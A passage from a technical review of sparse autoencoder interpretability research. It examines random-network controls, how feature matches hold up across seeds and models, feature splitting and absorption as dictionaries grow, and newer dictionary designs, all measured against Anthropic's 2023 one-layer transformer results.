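Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers and compared the trained models with three randomised versions. In the first, they redrew every weight at random but kept each matrix's mean and variance. In the second, they redrew everything except the trained tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The third was the Pythia model before training. As a noise control, they also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

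For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and scored their explanations mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct the activations were also similar for trained and randomised models in many settings.

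The noise control supports the single-token explanation, since the scores collapsed once tokens no longer had fixed vectors. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has zero entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so the features differed in a way that the interpretability scores did not reflect.

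Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks give interpretable features. One is that the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero quantities and D holds their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The sparse quantities are the same but lie along different directions, and an autoencoder can still try to recover them. The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They do not settle which explanation matters more.

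Heap and colleagues say the 2023 work found that automated scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. This is true for the promoted-token test and for features that are not single-token. But the median score for predicted activations, the 2023 measure closest to the one Heap and colleagues used, was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. The two studies therefore agree more than Heap and colleagues suggest, and together they make the activation scores for A/1 weak evidence of learned structure.

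Heap and colleagues scored only when features fire, not how they affect the output, so their result does not bear on the ablation evidence for the Arabic feature. They also say they do not claim that autoencoders capture nothing beyond what a random transformer contains, and they cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on models of chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a concept such as "serendipitous" rarely appears in the text itself, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

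### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. This tests the learned directions themselves, which the shuffled-weights control cannot do. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, and built three baselines:

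- a frozen decoder, in which every feature's direction stays at its random starting value and only the rest of the autoencoder learns;
- a frozen encoder, in which the rows that decide when features fire stay random, and only the thresholds and decoder directions learn;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

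The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, in which researchers swap feature activations between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check whether the model changes the country without changing other facts.

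The soft-frozen decoder comes much closer to full training than the other two baselines do. For one type of autoencoder, the fully trained version explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen decoder 79 per cent, the frozen encoder 60 per cent and the frozen decoder 58 per cent. On causal editing, a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels, against 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen decoder. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

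The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The Gemma dictionary has 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, so the one nearest to a given concept could reach about 0.67. Researchers who compare dictionaries commonly count two features as the same at a similarity of 0.7. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal, which makes its good scores less surprising.

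The probing result holds despite this objection, because the fully frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. Among tens of thousands, some will line up with any given concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one. Such chance matches matter less for the 2023 scores, which describe the typical feature of a dictionary with 4,096 entries, not the best feature for a chosen concept. The high interpretability scores are more worrying for A/1, since they suggest that even directions that have barely moved can easily pass an automated test with random counterexamples.

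In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 known features in artificial activations with 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four modern types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43 per cent. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent when every feature was equally common, so recovery was possible in principle.

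Good reconstruction is therefore not reliable evidence that the features are right. The experiment does not give an error rate for A/1, because it did not include the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty that Anthropic used in 2023, and A/1 has only 8 features per neuron. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They would consider it stronger evidence that a new method has learned real features if it clearly beat the frozen baselines. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder, trained on transformer A, would have been a useful third control in 2023.

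### A second transformer from a different seed

The team trained B/1, the dictionary for transformer B, on activations from different tokens than those used for A/1. If a feature in A/1 were an accident of one training run, B/1 would probably not contain a similar feature.

The researchers ran both transformers on the same 41 million tokens and recorded each feature's activation on every token. For each feature in A/1, they then found the feature in B/1 whose activations correlated most highly with its own. They could not compare the features' directions, because neuron 7 in transformer A, for example, does not correspond to neuron 7 in transformer B.

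The median of these best correlations was 0.72. When the team matched the neurons of the two transformers in the same way, the median was 0.46. Part of the gap may come from the number of candidates, since a feature can match any of 4,096 others and a neuron only 512. If two features were simple on/off signals that fired rarely and equally often, a correlation of 0.72 would mean they shared about 72 per cent of their firings. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the poorly matched features in A/1 could be ones that the two dictionaries split up differently, or cases where the two transformers learned different things.

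The four features that the team studied closely have better matches than the median feature:

| Feature in A/1 | Context | Best match in B/1 | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| A/1/2937 | DNA | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| A/1/2357 | Base64 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

The Arabic feature in B/1 is, if anything, slightly more specific to Arabic than the one in A/1, because it fires less on other text when it is weakly active.

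Bricken and colleagues also found features like theirs in earlier work on other models. One-layer Anthropic models with a different activation function had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and capital letters, and A/0 has a feature for each. Other researchers had reported detectors for German, French, title case and prime factors, and Nanda's replication also found a title-case feature. Models that process both images and text had neurons for regions such as Australia and Canada, which the team compares with features that predict place names. The team did not find clear counterparts for everything, and saw nothing like the emotion neurons in the image-and-text models. They made these comparisons by inspection, so the results are suggestive and don't measure how common such matches are.

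A match between two models also cannot rule out the text as the source of a feature. Two shuffled models would probably each give a feature for "span", and the two features would have a correlation close to 1 because both would fire on every "span". Agreement between A/1 and B/1 is better evidence for features like the base64 one, which depend on more than the identity of one token.

### Why the features' effects seemed to agree less

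Two features that fire on the same text can still affect the output differently, so the team also compared their logit weights. The two Arabic features' logit weights had a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.91 for their activations. A similar gap appeared throughout the dictionary.

The explanation lies in the interference weights around zero, which differ between models and belong to nearly all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose that Arabic tokens make up 1 per cent of the vocabulary and have a weight of 1 in both models. Suppose also that every token's weight includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.18, independent between the models. The variance that the two models share is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or about 0.010, and the random variance is 0.18², or about 0.032. The correlation is then

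0.010 / (0.010 + 0.032) ≈ 0.23

In this example, both models promote exactly the same tokens. The Arabic tokens lie more than five standard deviations above the rest in both models, yet the correlation is as low as the one the team measured.

The most extreme case is the PLOS ONE feature, A/1/3949, and its match B/1/3321, which both fire on "pone". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features give a high weight only to the full stop, so the negative correlation depends on the weights of thousands of irrelevant tokens. Those weights may not need to be accurate, since other parts of the network already make the tokens very unlikely.

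The direct way to compare effects would be to ablate every feature on every token and see which predictions get worse, but the team considered this too expensive. Instead, they calculated an attribution score for each feature at each token t in the text:

attribution = (activation at token t) × (logit weight of the token that actually comes next)

Suppose the "pone" feature has an activation of 5 and its logit weight for the full stop is 2. If a full stop comes next, the attribution is 5 × 2 = 10. The feature's weight for "banana" would affect the score only if "banana" followed "pone" somewhere in the text, so most accidental weights have no effect. The team computed these scores on a random sample of tokens and correlated them between the two models. The resulting attribution similarity agreed closely with activation similarity, so features that fire on the same tokens generally help to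 predict the same next tokens.

Activation correlation and attribution correlation are likely to agree somewhat because both include the activation. But if the two models' weights for the next token were unrelated and as often negative as positive, the attributions would have a correlation near zero even with identical activations. Bricken and colleagues conclude that activation correlation is a good enough proxy for both kinds of similarity in one-layer models. It might not be an adequate proxy in a deeper network.

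### Different seeds on the same model

The comparison between A/1 and B/1 changes both the transformer and the dictionary. A poor match could mean that the two transformers differ, or only that a second autoencoder trained on the same transformer would have learned a different dictionary. Later researchers separated these explanations by training several dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random seed. These dictionaries all describe the same activations, so their directions can be compared directly.

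In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a universal list of the features the model truly uses. An earlier EleutherAI post put the overlap at about 53 per cent for two TopK dictionaries and noted that many of the unshared features were interpretable. A person reviewing one dictionary therefore could not tell from how interpretable a feature is whether it would appear in another.

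The percentage of shared features depends on what counts as a match, so figures from different papers are hard to compare unless they use the same rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a looser measure and a stricter one. The looser one counts a feature as shared if any direction in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the feature's own direction. The stricter one pairs the features one to one, separately for the encoder rows and for the decoder directions, and counts a feature as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7.

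Agreement also depends on the dictionary's size and the type of autoencoder, and on both counts A/1 is in a fairly favourable position. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched dictionaries across seeds and found partners for 91.8 per cent of features at a size of 512, 87.0 per cent at 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared types of autoencoder with about 60 active features per token, using five seeds each. The type used in 2023, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, gave much more repeatable dictionaries than TopK:

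| Model | Features shared, TopK | Features shared, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.5% | 75.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.3% | 77.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 80.5% |

Paulo and Belrose found the same advantage for the older type of dictionary. If A/1 behaves like these dictionaries, about four in five of its features would reappear in a second dictionary trained on transformer A. That is a guess based on other models, and Bricken and colleagues compared A/1 only with a dictionary from transformer B. This estimate suggests that the 2023 method was more repeatable than the 30 per cent figure implies, and that much of the mismatch between A/1 and B/1 might come from differences between the transformers.

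The features that fail to reappear are not all noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average was about 0.75, but most features appeared in almost every run or almost none.

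The unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs, fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18 per cent of tokens against 0.44 per cent. Their automatic explanations mentioned substrings 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features, whose explanations more often described phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency.

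Individual unstable features did not reappear, but the region of activation space they covered did. To see how this can happen, suppose the activations vary equally in all directions within a plane. One dictionary might describe the plane with arrows pointing north, east, south and west, and another with arrows pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. No arrow in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any arrow in the other, but both sets cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with artificial data whose true features they knew. They also pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

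*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) argues that the dependence on seed is built into the training objective. The autoencoder's loss depends only on one layer's activations, not on the computations that produce or use them, so it has no term that singles out the model's own units. Dhor and Chen propose studying a coordinate-independent set of numbers that describes how a transformer's state changes from layer to layer. They prove that this set can be estimated reliably, but it is not a list of readable features. Under their criterion, two copies of one architecture trained from different seeds counted as distinct models. This doesn't contradict the 2023 matches, since two networks can respond to the same contexts while differing in other ways.

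Even perfect agreement between seeds would not prove that the features are correct. Every run uses the same L1 penalty, so if the penalty favours combined entries over separate ones, it may do so in every run. Comparing types of autoencoder gives some reason for this concern. TopK autoencoders recovered the most planted features in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, but on real models their dictionaries agree less from seed to seed than those of the older type.

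## What changes as the dictionary grows: feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues chose the size of A/1, and their findings depend on it. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they call feature splitting. If the splitting eventually stops at a fixed set of units inside the transformer, A/1 is a rough approximation of that set. If it never stops, a review of all 4,096 entries covers only one of many possible lists.

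### Base64 at three sizes

The smallest dictionary, A/0, has one base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A/1 has three that together seem to cover the same tokens, and A/2 has many more. One of the three in A/1 is A/1/2357, the feature from the close study. The team had noticed that it did not fire on parts of base64 strings and wanted to know why.

A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters and A/1/2364 mainly on digits. They promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues think the reason is the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so Bq89mp becomes Bq, 89 and mp. After a single-digit token, the next token will therefore not be a digit, even in a random string. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so if we treat the next token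 as a single random character, ruling out digits leaves 54 options and lowers the model's loss on that token by ln(64/54), or about 0.17.

The third feature, A/1/1544, had no obvious rule. The clue was that it responds particularly strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. Base64 encodes three bytes (24 bits) as four characters of 6 bits each. A space is the byte 00100000, so the bits of three spaces regroup as 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 encodes as I, C, A and g.

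The team guessed that A/1/1544 fires on base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for plain English text. To check, they searched each feature's strongest examples for the substring that decodes to the most printable ASCII characters. They couldn't simply decode each example from its start, because base64 decodes in groups of four characters and a passage can begin in the middle of a group. The examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decode to ASCII, and none of the examples for the other two features did. Such a search will find a few readable characters in any string by chance, but this should be no more likely for one feature than for another.

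ASCII text encoded in base64 is also easier to predict than random base64. Printable ASCII characters have codes from 32 to 126, so the first character in each group of four must be between I and Z or between a and f, which leaves 24 of the 64 base64 characters. A model that recognises encoded text could rule out the other 40 at those positions.

The team had not set out to look for this distinction. Bricken and colleagues suggest taking the same approach to larger models, using a small dictionary to find out what kinds of behaviour a model has and a larger one to study the details.

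### Words that divide by context

A/0/341, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose, also has narrower relatives in A/2, and their effects on the output are narrower too:

| Feature | Where it fires | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
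| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which slightly different sets of noun phrases follow.

Small dictionaries contain many features that fire strongly on one token and seem to fire on every instance of it. One such feature fires on " P", a capital P at the start of a word, as when the tokeniser splits "Pattern" into " P" and "attern". At first these features looked like a bug, because a transformer does not need its MLP layer to learn what usually follows " P". The matrices that lead directly from a token's vector to the output can store that. In larger dictionaries the team found, by hand, a whole set of " P" features that fire in different contexts and promote different continuations. They concluded that the transformer has many context-dependent " P" features, which a small dictionary combines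 into one.

Common words have the largest families. A/4 has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, and the team saw the same pattern for "a", "of" and punctuation such as full stops. Some features in the larger dictionaries are narrower still, such as A/2/12310, which predicts the 19 in COVID-19. In A/4, a chain of features seems to have memorised part of a warranty disclaimer that appears at the top of many open-source software files. Each feature promotes the token that activates the next one. The team saw this kind of memorisation only in runs with many features.

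### Linking features across sizes

To trace which features descend from which, the team needed a similarity measure that works when one feature fires much more often than the other. If a broad feature fires with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on 100 of those tokens, the ordinary cosine similarity of their activations is 100 / √(1,000 × 100), or about 0.32, which suggests a weak relationship. The team instead calculated the similarity only over the tokens on which one feature fires, then only over those on which the other fires, and kept the larger value. This "masked" similarity is 1 in the example, because the two features' activations are identical over the narrow feature's 100 tokens. The team drew a line between features whose masked similarity was above about 0.4, a threshold chosen to keep the picture readable.

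Bricken and colleagues found that features at one dictionary size can both split and merge to form the features at the next, so a narrow feature can have more than one broad parent and the resulting graph is not a tree. A natural reason is that token-in-context features combine a token with a context. A feature for "the" in physics, for example, can descend from both a general "the" feature and a general physics feature. Small dictionaries often have the pure token feature or the pure context feature, and larger ones have the combinations.

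A line in this graph can connect features that don't share a meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined the idea behind the measure, that a parent feature should be active whenever its child is. In one of the paper's dictionaries, a feature that fires on 20 per cent of tokens and has no evident meaning counts as the parent of most of the others. Another feature fires on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political parties counts as its child.

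The 2023 measure has the same weakness, because cosine similarity ignores scale. If a parent feature fires at a constant 0.05 on every token where the child fires at 5, their masked similarity is 1. Weak firing on unrelated text is common in A/1, so some lines in a graph built this way are probably accidental. The mathematics example is more reliable because its features also make sense together.

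Feature directions, which do not depend on this measure, also form families. The team mapped the features of A/0, A/1 and A/2 in two dimensions with a standard method that tries to keep similar directions close together. The features for base64 and those for Arabic script each formed a tight cluster.

### The conjecture about true features

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were large enough. These features come in groups whose directions lie very close together. A dictionary with too few entries covers roughly the same ground with less specific features.

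*Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that features in a group point in similar directions mainly because they have similar effects. For example, several features that fire on full stops in different contexts would all promote tokens that start with a space and a capital letter, so the model would produce similar neuron activations for them. Elhage and colleagues' earlier toy models had no features with similar effects, and the feature directions spread out roughly evenly.

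If the conjecture is right, the exact size of a dictionary matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary gives a usable summary of a large one. The " P" features would each combine several true features, and the three base64 features in A/1 would be a partial refinement of A/0/45.

The team also considered that there might be no correct number of features, because the transformer might represent some things as continuous families, which they call feature manifolds. Researchers have since found that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week around a circle. Suppose a dictionary has to describe points on a circle of radius 1, using one active feature per point. With 4 evenly spaced directions, the worst squared error is 0.5. With 8 it is about 0.15, and with 16 about 0.04. Adding features keeps reducing the error, so there is no correct number at which to stop. Splitting in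 a trained dictionary would look much the same if the transformer instead had a large but finite set of features.

In a January 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the Anthropic team reported that its newer work still gave no clear evidence that the features it found were the true ones, or that it had found all of them. The team thought this was less surprising given feature splitting, and left open whether features are more than a useful abstraction.

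### Two readings of token-in-context features

The hundred "the" features surprised the team. It makes sense for a model to distinguish the German "die", which means "the", from the English "die". It is less clear why a model should distinguish "the" in physics from "the" in mathematics. It could instead have one feature for "the" and another for physics, and activate both. Researchers call this a compositional code, as opposed to a local code, which has a separate unit for each combination.

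The transformer may use a compositional code that the dictionary turns into a local one, because one active feature is sparser than two. If so, better training methods might recover the compositional features from the same transformer. Alternatively, the transformer itself may use a local code.

Bricken and colleagues think the second reading is at least partly right, because separate features for "the" and physics can only add their effects on the logits. Suppose the logit for "Lagrangian" should rise by 4 after "the" in physics text, but stay the same after "the" elsewhere and after other words in physics text. If the two features each add 0, the logit doesn't rise where it should. If each adds 2, it rises by the right amount there, but it also rises by 2 after every "the" in a cookery book. Only a unit that responds to the combination of "the" and physics can get all these cases right.

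This is a good reason to expect some local coding, but it does not show how much there is. If "Lagrangian" is already extremely unlikely in a cookery book, 2 extra points there barely affect the model's predictions, and the compositional code is nearly as good as the local one.

### Why the L1 penalty favours splitting

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues for the first reading and attributes the splitting to the L1 penalty. Suppose the transformer has a general feature for base64 and a more specific one for encoded text, their directions are at right angles, and both have strength 1 on some token. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. As in the earlier two-neuron example, a single merged entry rebuilds the same vector exactly, with a penalty proportional to √2, or about 1.41, which is 29 per cent less.

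Merging two features into one entry has the same benefit however the transformer uses them, so a merged entry in A/1 is weak evidence that the transformer has a matching unit.

The L1 account also explains the other observations about split features. Take three directions at right angles, for "the", mathematics and physics. The merged entry for "the" in mathematics points along (1, 1, 0) and the one for "the" in physics along (1, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. They form a cluster because they share the "the" direction. Larger dictionaries look more specific because they have room for rarer combinations, such as "the" with mathematics and topology. The lists of promoted words get narrower because logit weights in a one-layer model are almost linear, so a merged entry promotes whatever its parts promote. A combination of "the" and algebra would promote "quotient" even if the transformer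 had no feature for the combination.

Till worries that merged entries also crowd out rare features. Suppose a dictionary has one free entry, which could represent either a merged pair or a rare feature of strength 1 that the dictionary otherwise misses. Let the loss be the squared error plus 0.2 times the total activation. Allowing for the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, the merged entry reduces the loss by about 0.11 each time the pair occurs, and the rare feature's entry reduces it by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. The merged entry therefore gives the lower total loss if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature. "The" in mathematical text is far more common than most features a model represents, so a dictionary could gain a hundred "the" features while still missing many rarer ones.

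To test his explanation, Till proposed adding a term to the training loss that penalises directions that are not at right angles to each other. If the transformer's own features lie close together, this should make the reconstruction much worse. A commenter under the post tried a version of this on the MLP output of a one-layer model, with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 with about 17 active features per token to 0.828 with about 18. This small drop suggests that the tight clusters are not essential for good reconstruction, but the commenter called the experiment "quick and dirty", and nobody checked whether the new features were more compositional.

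### When a broad feature develops gaps

In the base64 example, encoded text never occurs without base64, so the specific feature is never active alone. This dependence can affect training even when the dictionary has no spare entries. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data containing four features at right angles, each of strength 1, and a dictionary with exactly four entries. When the features fired independently, training recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, which fired on 5 per cent of inputs, occur only with a general feature that fired on 25 per cent.

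The L1 penalty explains this result. With a separate entry for each feature, the penalty is 1 on the 20 per cent of inputs where the general feature occurs alone and 2 on the 5 per cent where both features occur, for an average of 0.30. If the second entry instead represents the two features merged, the average is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27. The trained dictionary learned this lower-penalty arrangement, which is called feature absorption. Its entry for the general feature had the right direction but stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the other entry pointed along the sum of the two feature directions.

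Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction contains a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as 6510's does, but 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount of that direction. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", ablating 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from 1085's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect.

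Splitting without absorption can be harmless. Another Gemma dictionary has one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case l and another for those that start with a capital L. Anyone who finds both can combine them, and a classifier that used both recognised the letter much better than one that used either alone. Absorption is worse because the gaps in the broad feature look arbitrary. The researchers found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

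Because of absorption, a broad feature may cover only what related narrower features in the same dictionary leave out, rather than summarising them. A/1 has at least one likely case, the Arabic feature that does not fire on "al-". This could be a serious problem for enumerative safety, because a feature for deceptive writing might not fire on forged invoices, for example, if another feature covered those.

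The penalty does not always favour narrow features, however. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a shared parent direction is the cheaper description. They consider a family of child features whose directions each combine a common parent direction with a part of their own, of length α. Their penalty charges λ for each active feature, whatever its strength. If k children are active at once, describing them separately costs λk and gives no error. Using only the parent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the missing individual parts. The parent is therefore cheaper when

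λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three. With only one active child there is no threshold, because the parent and the child would each use one feature, and only the child's description is exact. Token-in-context features usually fall into this last case, since a given "the" usually belongs to one topic. Under this kind of penalty, a dictionary with enough entries would therefore always do better with separate features for "the" in algebra and "the" in physics.

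The formula predicted the crossover in artificial data to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, and dictionaries trained on such data matched it in 12 of 16. Public dictionaries for Pythia-160M also showed the predicted pattern in held-out groups of related nouns. But when the researchers added a family's parent direction to the model's activations, the output moved towards the parent category by the same median amount as when they added a child's direction. It may therefore be impossible to tell from effects on the output whether the general feature or the specific one is the true unit.

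### Whether any size is the right one

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, test both parts of the 2023 account, that small dictionaries cover roughly the same ground as large ones and that large ones come closer to the basic units. The first test, called stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some can replace similar features in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect from splitting. Others improve it when added, so they carry information it lacked. An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, also reports a mixture of similar and entirely new features. Bricken and colleagues had a hint that small dictionaries are incomplete, since their larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer features, and they suspected that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer transformer.

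For the second test, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary instead of on the model's activations. Many of these directions turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. This supports the L1 account, under which a larger dictionary would use entries for merged features. Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds both missing features and compounds of existing ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of this kind do not provide a unique and complete list of basic units. They advise researchers to look for such units by other methods or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

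Choosing a small dictionary to avoid compounds causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when a dictionary has fewer entries than there are true features, its entries mix in parts of correlated features. The reconstruction error causes this, not the L1 penalty. Suppose the dictionary has only one entry in the earlier example, where a general feature is active on a quarter of inputs and a specific one on a fifth of those. The squared error is smallest when the entry leans about 13 degrees from the general direction towards the specific one. The entry then represents "base64, and a little bit of encoded text" even on inputs with no encoded text. So A/0/45 may be a slightly contaminated version of the general base64 feature, if the transformer has one.

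### Dictionaries designed to keep general features

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests several dictionaries inside one. For example, the first few hundred entries might have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few thousand, and finally the whole set. An early entry for "starts with S" is discouraged from staying inactive on "short", because the smallest dictionary may have no entry for "short" to take over. On artificial data with parent and child features, an ordinary autoencoder of the right size failed to represent the parent whenever a child was active, while the nested version avoided this.

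*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews how the nested dictionaries performed on a standard set of tests with Gemma 2 2B. They had substantially less absorption and splitting and fewer compound features than other types, with competitive reconstruction, and their performance held steady or improved as they grew. They did not fully solve these problems, and the method does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

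Cao and colleagues go further and arrange the dictionary's features in a tree. A child feature can fire only if its assigned parent fires, and the parents must reconstruct as much as they can before the children refine the result. They report that this method finds more parent-child pairs with related meanings than other methods, and matches or beats them on absorption and splitting.

Such methods are useful when someone wants a general feature without gaps, for instance to monitor a model. They do little to show whether the transformer itself has a hierarchy, because an autoencoder designed to produce general features with specific ones beneath them will tend to produce that structure, just as the 2023 design tends to produce merged features.

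### What the best possible dictionary would look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks which dictionaries the 2023 objective favours when training works perfectly. Without assuming anything about how the data arose, he proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that turns on only while another feature is active. For example, it can't contain both a "base64" feature and one for "encoded text within base64". The objective therefore requires the splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw, so the splitting does not show that the network lacks a general base64 feature.

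Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary grows without limit, its entries keep dividing until each ray of data, meaning all the activation vectors that point in exactly the same direction, has its own entry. This is a serious problem for the 2023 conjecture as originally stated, which defined the true features as whatever an unlimited dictionary would return. For this objective, an unlimited dictionary returns something close to a list of the training data. No real dictionary comes near that limit. The size at which Dorrell's mathematics guarantees this behaviour grows with the square of the number of data points, and for A/1's 8 billion training vectors it would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ entries.

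Training may also fail to find the optimal dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Some features occurred only together with a parent feature, and in theory the best dictionary merges each of these with its parent. None of the 200 runs merged a pair under the paper's definition, and none recovered the full set of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data had. The best match for a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no merges or full recoveries.

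Plascencia's runs did not resample dead features, and their data had about eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions. These differences from A/1 could matter, but the runs are still a reason not to assume that A/1 resembles the theoretical optimum. The L1 arithmetic shows which solutions the objective favours, and absorption in language-model dictionaries shows that this bias has real effects, but neither shows how many of A/1's token-in-context features are artefacts.

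The training objective would produce splitting whether or not the transformer has a fixed set of finely divided features, so splitting is no longer good evidence for such a set. Most of the later work fits the looser claim that a small dictionary gives an approximate and incomplete overview of a larger one. The share of entries that people find interpretable also depends on the dictionary's size. Narrow features are often easier to explain than broad ones, so a larger dictionary could score better without describing the transformer's own units more accurately. Shi and colleagues similarly note in their survey that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several.

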